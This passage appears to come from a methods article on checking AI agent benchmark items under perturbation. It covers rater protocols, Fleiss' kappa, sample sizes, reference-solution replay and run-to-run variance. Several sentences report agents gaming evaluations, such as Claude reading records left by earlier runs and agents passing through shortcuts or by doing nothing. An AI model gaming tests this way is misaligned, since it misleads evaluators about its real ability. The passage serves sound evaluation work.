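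Scoring errors can compound across steps in the same way. Wang and colleagues also use a stricter measure, which counts a task as solved only if the outcome is correct and every step is valid. If the step check wrongly rejected 2% of valid steps, with each error independent of the others, an agent that made no mistakes would pass a 20-step task 67% of the time.

### Faults in the original tasks

A task can be faulty before anyone alters it. In 2025, Cuadron and colleagues found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench. When Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26, accuracy rose but robustness did not consistently improve.

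This is roughly what we would expect, because their robustness score is a ratio of two accuracies. Suppose an agent always fails the faulty tasks, but solves 80% of the sound ones in their original form and 72% after the changes. On the 26 sound tasks, its robustness is 0.72 / 0.80 = 0.90. On all 50 tasks, its accuracy is 41.6% before the changes and 37.4% after them, but the ratio is still 0.90 because the faulty tasks lower both accuracies in the same proportion.

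Reporting the loss in percentage points would make the agent look less fragile than it is, because it loses 8 points on the sound tasks but only about 4 on the full set, which includes the faulty ones. The ratio can also change if the agent sometimes passes faulty tasks. For example, if the answer key wrongly requires the database to stay unchanged, an agent that gives up after an altered output will pass.

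Small samples add to the uncertainty. With 26 tasks, each is worth almost 4 percentage points, so one or two can noticeably change a robustness score. *AgentNoiseBench* may use even fewer airline tasks. The models' original airline scores are all multiples of 1/48, which fits 12 tasks with four attempts each. Those tasks come from τ²-Bench, the successor to the benchmark that Cuadron and colleagues examined. If τ²-Bench kept even a few of the earlier benchmark's errors, they could affect a sizeable share of such a small sample.

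## Checking agent test items before counting failures

Benchmarks record many failures that are not the agent's fault, even when nobody has altered the tasks. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) re-examined 150 recorded failures from five benchmarks in which agents operate websites and desktop software. They judged 23 of the verdicts (15.3%) to be wrong. In 16 cases, the agent had completed the task but the scoring program rejected the result. In the other 7, the task was broken. For example, one task was to find the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery. Altering such tasks leaves these faults in place and may add new ones.

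### Guidance from 2025 and 2026

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) provides a checklist based on two conditions. An agent should be able to complete a task if and only if it has the ability being tested, and the scorer should pass an attempt if and only if the attempt succeeded. Of the ten popular benchmarks the paper assessed, seven fell short on the first condition and seven on the second. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends tasks on which two experts would independently reach the same pass or fail verdict.

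Official guidance is less developed. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited comments until 31 March 2026 on a draft guide announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. A best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, leaves problems specific to agents to other publications, including NIST's draft and the paper by Rabanser and colleagues.

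Checking solutions and scorers is therefore established practice for agent benchmarks. However, the procedure for deciding whether an altered task is still the same task is mostly inferred from the text-attack studies.

### Asking what the agent must do

Raters should first see the altered version without the original, along with everything else the agent would have, such as the policy, the tool descriptions and the date. They write down what the agent must do, what it must not do, and what it would have to look up or ask. They then see the original, with the differences highlighted, and say whether any goal, limit or needed fact differs. They answer "no", "yes" or "can't tell", and if they answer "yes" they name the difference.

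The order matters because people who have read the original may fill gaps from memory. In the earlier refund example, a rater who sees only the version without the deadline will write that either payment method is acceptable, but someone who read the original first might assume that the deadline still applied. This order is inferred from studies in which readers labeled altered texts without seeing the originals, and it still needs testing on agent tasks.

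Asking raters to name a difference avoids the generous answers that people tend to give when asked about similarity. Average ratings, such as the minimum of 4 out of 5 that Morris and colleagues proposed, suit small losses of nuance. But if one rater in ten notices that "card" has replaced "bank transfer", that rater is right, and the average will hide the change. For agent tasks, a single named difference should therefore be enough for the item to be checked again.

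Raters should not see the answer key during this step, because if they know the expected answer, they may not notice that the task never mentions it. The rubric for auditors in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) requires that the agent, which can't see the tests, be able to find everything it needs in the prompt, the files or standard knowledge of the field. If it can't, the rubric treats the task as at fault, even if the agent also made mistakes of its own.

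Training raters before they start labeling is established practice in text annotation. For the AdvGLUE benchmark, Wang and colleagues gave each annotator 20 unaltered items and showed the correct answer after each one. Only annotators who got at least 85% right went on to the altered items.

The tester should also mix in control pairs without telling the raters which they are. Some have two identical versions, and others contain a deliberate fault, such as a changed amount, "must" changed to "should", or a swap of buyer and seller. Text studies used controls mainly to catch careless workers, but controls can also correct the result. Let r be the share of real pairs that raters reject, d the share of planted faults they reject, and e the share of unchanged pairs they reject. If v is the true share of invalid items, then r = vd + (1 − v)e, so

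v = (r − e) / (d − e).

If raters reject 6% of the real pairs, 90% of the planted faults and 3% of the unchanged pairs, about 3.4% of the real pairs are invalid, assuming the controls are about as hard to judge as the real pairs. If the planted faults are too obvious, raters will catch a larger share of them than of real faults, and the estimate will be too low. Unchanged pairs are easier to accept than faithful rewordings, so the controls should also include some rewordings that experts have already approved.

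### Measuring agreement with Fleiss' kappa

Two raters who accept nearly every item will agree most of the time, even if neither reads carefully. Fleiss' kappa adjusts for this by comparing the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance.

| Task | "Same" | "Different" | Share of rater pairs that agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0 | 1.0 |
| B | 5 | 0 | 1.0 |
| C | 4 | 1 | 0.6 |
| D | 1 | 4 | 0.6 |
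| E | 0 | 5 | 1.0 |

Five raters form ten pairs. On task C, the four who answered "same" form six agreeing pairs, so the agreement is 0.6. In general, if n raters judge item i and nᵢⱼ of them choose category j, the agreement on that item is

Pᵢ = (Σⱼ nᵢⱼ² − n) / (n(n − 1)).

The average over the five tasks, P̄, is 0.84. Of the 25 ratings, 60% are "same" and 40% are "different", so two ratings picked at random would match with probability Pₑ = 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. Kappa is then

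κ = (P̄ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ) = (0.84 − 0.52) / 0.48 ≈ 0.67.

Wang and colleagues call values from 0.4 to 0.6 moderate agreement and values from 0.6 to 0.8 substantial.

Kappa can mislead when nearly all the items are good. Suppose all five raters accept 45 of 50 pairs, and four of the five accept each of the other five pairs. Raw agreement is 96%, but the agreement expected by chance is slightly higher, so kappa is −0.02. If the tester then adds ten planted faults that everyone rejects, kappa rises to 0.89, although no rating of a real pair has changed. Testers should report raw agreement alongside kappa and leave the planted faults out of both.

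Judges can also differ enough to change the main result. Dong and colleagues had two groups of people and two judge models review the same 104 failures, which included every case where the models disagreed. Agreement among all four was only 0.36 by Fleiss' kappa. The share of verdicts judged wrong ranged from 7.7% for one model to 20.2% for one human group.

High agreement doesn't show that the raters are right. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) audited the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents on technical work at a computer's command line. Two AI coding assistants agreed well on which kind of defect, if any, each task had (a kappa of 0.80). But the audit procedure missed 28.6% of the 28 tasks that the maintainers eventually repaired, and only 57.1% of the tasks it flagged were among those 28. These figures may overstate the procedure's accuracy,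 because it had helped to identify the tasks that needed repair.

### Disputed items and expert raters

When raters disagree, the tester should first find out why. If one rater overlooked a sentence and changes their answer after rereading it, the task may be clear. If both readings still seem reasonable, an agent could choose either. The tester can then reword the task, accept both outcomes, or let the simulated customer answer a question about it.

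Wang and colleagues dropped disputed items from AdvGLUE. This is practical when a program can generate thousands more, but an agent benchmark may have only 50 tasks. Disputed items that nobody can repair should go in a separate category. Dong and colleagues, for example, left 5 of 150 cases as unclear. If all five verdicts were wrong, the share of wrong verdicts would rise from 15.3% to 18.7%.

Ordinary readers can judge whether a reworded request to move a flight keeps its meaning, but tasks that depend on technical terms or professional rules may need expert raters. Many readers would accept the change from "standard deviation" to "variance measure" in the test by Zhou and colleagues. But variance is the square of the standard deviation, so an agent might enter 9 where the tool expects 3. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) reports that experts reviewed 50 tasks from BIXBench, a benchmark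 of biological data analysis, and revised the question, the answer or both in 17. If experts are too scarce to check everything, they should at least check a sample of the technical items that other raters have accepted.

### How many items to check

If a share v of the items is broken, a random sample of n items contains no broken ones with probability (1 − v)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with finding none:

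v = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

If a check of 50 items finds none broken, the true rate of broken items could still be as high as about 5.8%. The limit is about 3% for a sample of 100 and 1% for 300.

The estimated share of invalid items also depends on how the tester treats ambiguous ones. In Zhou and colleagues' audit, 3 of the 46 parameter descriptions were ambiguous. Counting them as invalid raises the estimate for that type of change from zero to 6.5%, with a 95% interval from about 2% to 18%. A tester should therefore decide what counts as invalid before seeing the ratings, and sample each type of change separately.

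The number of items testers need to sample depends on how often the agent fails. Suppose an agent fails 5% of the altered items overall and 90% of the invalid ones. For invalid items to cause at most a tenth of its failures, they must make up no more than about 0.56% of the test. To show this with 95% confidence, testers would have to check about 540 randomly chosen items and find none invalid. Many agent benchmarks have fewer items than that, so their testers should check every one.

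These formulas also assume faults are independent. Ten rewordings of one task may all lose the same detail, so checking 30 rewordings of three tasks gives less information than checking one rewording of each of 30 tasks.

### Checking successes as well as failures

If reviewers check only the failures because there are fewer of them, every item they reject lowers the agent's failure rate, even when the item was sound. Suppose an agent fails 60 of 1,000 sound items, and reviewers mistakenly reject 10% of the items they review. If they review only the failures, they remove six, and the failure rate falls from 6% to 5.4% (54 of 994). If they review everything, they also remove about 94 successes, and the rate stays at 6% (54 of 900).

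Recorded successes can also be wrong. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench. In those tasks the customer asks for something the airline doesn't allow, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, so the correct result is an unchanged database. An agent that gives up after a confusing tool output would also pass, which would hide its fragility. Dong and colleagues reviewed only failures, so their study can't show how many successes were wrong.

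Reviewers should not know whether an agent passed the item, because someone who knows that a strong model failed may look harder for a flaw in the item. The simplest way to ensure this is to finish the item review before running any agents. Reviewers who check the scorer's verdicts need to see what the agent did, but the tester can still hide the verdicts and mix successes with failures.

Reviewers need full records. When Dong and colleagues removed the screenshots, one judge model identified 8 wrongly rejected correct results instead of 14, and the other identified 6 instead of 10. NIST found that its automated review of agent transcripts detected shortcuts more reliably when it included information about the intended solution. This information is particularly useful for reviewing successes, where a shortcut can look like ordinary good work.

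### Replaying solutions and testing the scorer

Reading a task can't show whether the software behind it works. Four further checks involve running it.

| Check | What a good result shows | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Replay a reference solution | At least one route leads to a result the scorer accepts | Whether an agent could find that route, and whether the scorer accepts other correct results |
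| Run the scorer on known good and bad end states | The scorer handles those states correctly | How it handles states that nobody thought of |
| Ask people to attempt the altered task | People can solve it with the information given | Whether the agent has the same access and enough time |
| Have several strong models attempt it | One genuine success shows that the task is solvable | If all of them fail, whether the task is impossible or just hard |

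A reference solution is a known set of steps that completes the task. Anthropic, Zhu and colleagues, and Buchanan and colleagues all recommend or use one. Running it is an especially good way to catch tasks that have stopped working since release. In 12 of the 28 faulty Terminal-Bench tasks, something outside the task had changed, such as a software package or a website. Cheaper judge models agreed poorly about which tasks had this problem, with kappas of 0.21 to 0.41, so Buchanan and colleagues relied on rerunning the solution. Where time or memory limits were too tight, they raised them, generally to at least 1.5 times what the solution needed.

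In a perturbation test, however, replaying the original solution can hide an invalid item. In the earlier example, where the tester raised only the displayed fare of the 18:00 flight, a script that books that flight still passes because it does not use the fares that would mislead a sensible agent. Someone who has not seen the original task should work out a solution from the altered task alone, using only the tools and information the agent has. This recommendation is again an inference, but it follows directly from how replay works.

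To test the scorer, the tester prepares several end states by hand. For a flight change, the good ones include the correct reservation reached in two different ways. The bad ones include an untouched database, the right flight on the wrong day, and the right change with an unrequested cancellation.

Checking test items can change an agent's score substantially. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce research results. The benchmark had faults, including a scorer that marked "96.12" wrong because the reference answer was "96.124991…". After Anthropic fixed the faults and gave the model a less restrictive agent program, the score rose to 95%. Anthropic doesn't report how much of the increase came from each change.

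Attempts by other agents are useful mainly when they succeed. A model with a 5% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt will fail 20 times in a row about 36% of the time. Anthropic advises that when a leading model fails all 100 attempts, the task is usually broken, but it could also be beyond current models. Zhu and colleagues suggest looking for odd patterns, such as agents consistently failing an easy task, which may be impossible, or succeeding only on difficult tasks, which may mean they found a shortcut.

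These attempts can't replace the comparison by raters, because an agent that overlooks an alteration can pass even if the correct answer has changed.

### Running the original task more than once

Agents often give different results when they repeat the same task. Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of solving each task, and the perturbation has no effect. If the tester runs each version once, the agent will solve the original and fail the altered version on 16% of the tasks (0.8 × 0.2). On another 16%, it will fail the original and solve the altered version. A tester who counts only the first group would wrongly report that the perturbation makes the agent fail.

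The attack success rate has the same problem when a system's results vary between runs, because it starts from cases that the system got right. If we select the tasks this agent passed once, its original success rate is 100% by selection, but it passes the altered versions 80% of the time, an apparent loss of 20 points. To avoid this, the tester can include all the tasks, or choose tasks using one set of runs and measure success using new runs.

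Rabanser and colleagues measure this variation by running each task several times. A task's consistency is (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the share of successful runs. It is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0 if it succeeds half the time, and 0.36 if it succeeds 80% of the time. A low average consistency over the original tasks suggests that single runs will be unreliable.

Each run should start from a clean environment. Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage on some internal tests by reading records left by earlier runs. In a booking test, a reservation left over from the run on the original task could make the altered task easier, or make it impossible by taking the last seat.

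Time limits can also cause failures. Buchanan and colleagues found that more than half of the failed runs on the repaired benchmark timed out. Extending the limit closed a 20-point gap between agent programs running the same model, GPT-5.4. A perturbation that only adds a few steps could therefore cause failures that a longer limit would prevent. Testers should report timeouts separately and, if possible, repeat those runs with more time.

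### A worked report

In this invented example, a tester writes one rewording for each of 200 tasks. The raters accept 186 rewordings, find a changed requirement in 8 and can't agree on 6. The tester then runs both versions of each task five times and reports the results with and without the questionable tasks.

| Tasks included | Original success | Reworded success | Loss in points (95% interval) |
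|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 | 80.0% | 74.0% | 6.0 (2.1 to 9.9) |
| 192, without the 8 changed tasks | 80.0% | 76.7% | 3.3 (−0.2 to 6.9) |
| 186, also without the 6 disputed tasks | 80.2% | 77.6% | 2.6 (−1.0 to 6.2) |

The tester calculates each interval from the losses on individual tasks. If s is the standard deviation of these losses and T is the number of tasks, the interval is the average loss plus or minus 1.96 × s/√T. Here s is 28 points for the full set and 25 points for each of the other two.

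The 8 changed tasks are only 4% of the set, but they account for 28 of the 60 successes lost to rewording. Without them, the data are compatible with both no loss and a loss of almost 7 points, so it would be wrong to report that the agent is robust. If nearly all the variation between tasks is due to chance, running each version 20 times instead of 5 would halve the width of the intervals and might settle the question.

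The report should also list:

- every excluded task, with both versions and the reason for excluding it
- how often raters caught the planted faults and wrongly rejected the unchanged pairs
- raw agreement and kappa for the real pairs
- any repairs, and whether the tester made them before or after seeing results
- the model version, the number of runs, the time limit and the number of timeouts

Much of this follows from the reporting rules of Zhu and colleagues, who ask benchmark developers to describe unavoidable flaws, estimate their effect and report statistical uncertainty. None of the ten benchmarks they assessed met all the reporting criteria. For an example of such reporting, *Automating ML for Science* (2026) reports how much results vary between runs and names the lack of a comparison with human researchers as its main gap.

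Filtering can remove items that are hard but fair. Raters are more likely to disagree about long requests with several conditions, and agents may really be fragile on such requests. Terminal-Bench shows that this concern is reasonable. Of the 28 faulty tasks, 19 were classed as hard and only 2 as easy, so deleting them all would have removed many of the benchmark's difficult tasks.

Buchanan and colleagues repaired the tasks instead. One task's scorer required a database file to stay exactly the same, a requirement that was missing from the instructions. The repair added it and left the rest of the challenge in place. They warn that some other proposed repairs only hid the symptom, for example by making the scorer less strict. After the repairs, some agents' accuracy rose by more than 10 points, while the two weakest agents scored slightly lower.

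If an item can't be repaired, the tester should exclude it only for a specific difference or an ambiguity that remains after discussion, never because it is difficult or many agents failed it. The tester can also use results on the original versions to check whether the filter removed harder tasks. In the worked example, the agent succeeded in 77% of its runs on the original versions of the 14 questionable tasks, compared with 80% on the rest. The filter therefore didn't remove tasks that were much harder to begin with, although 14 tasks are too few to rule out a moderate difference.
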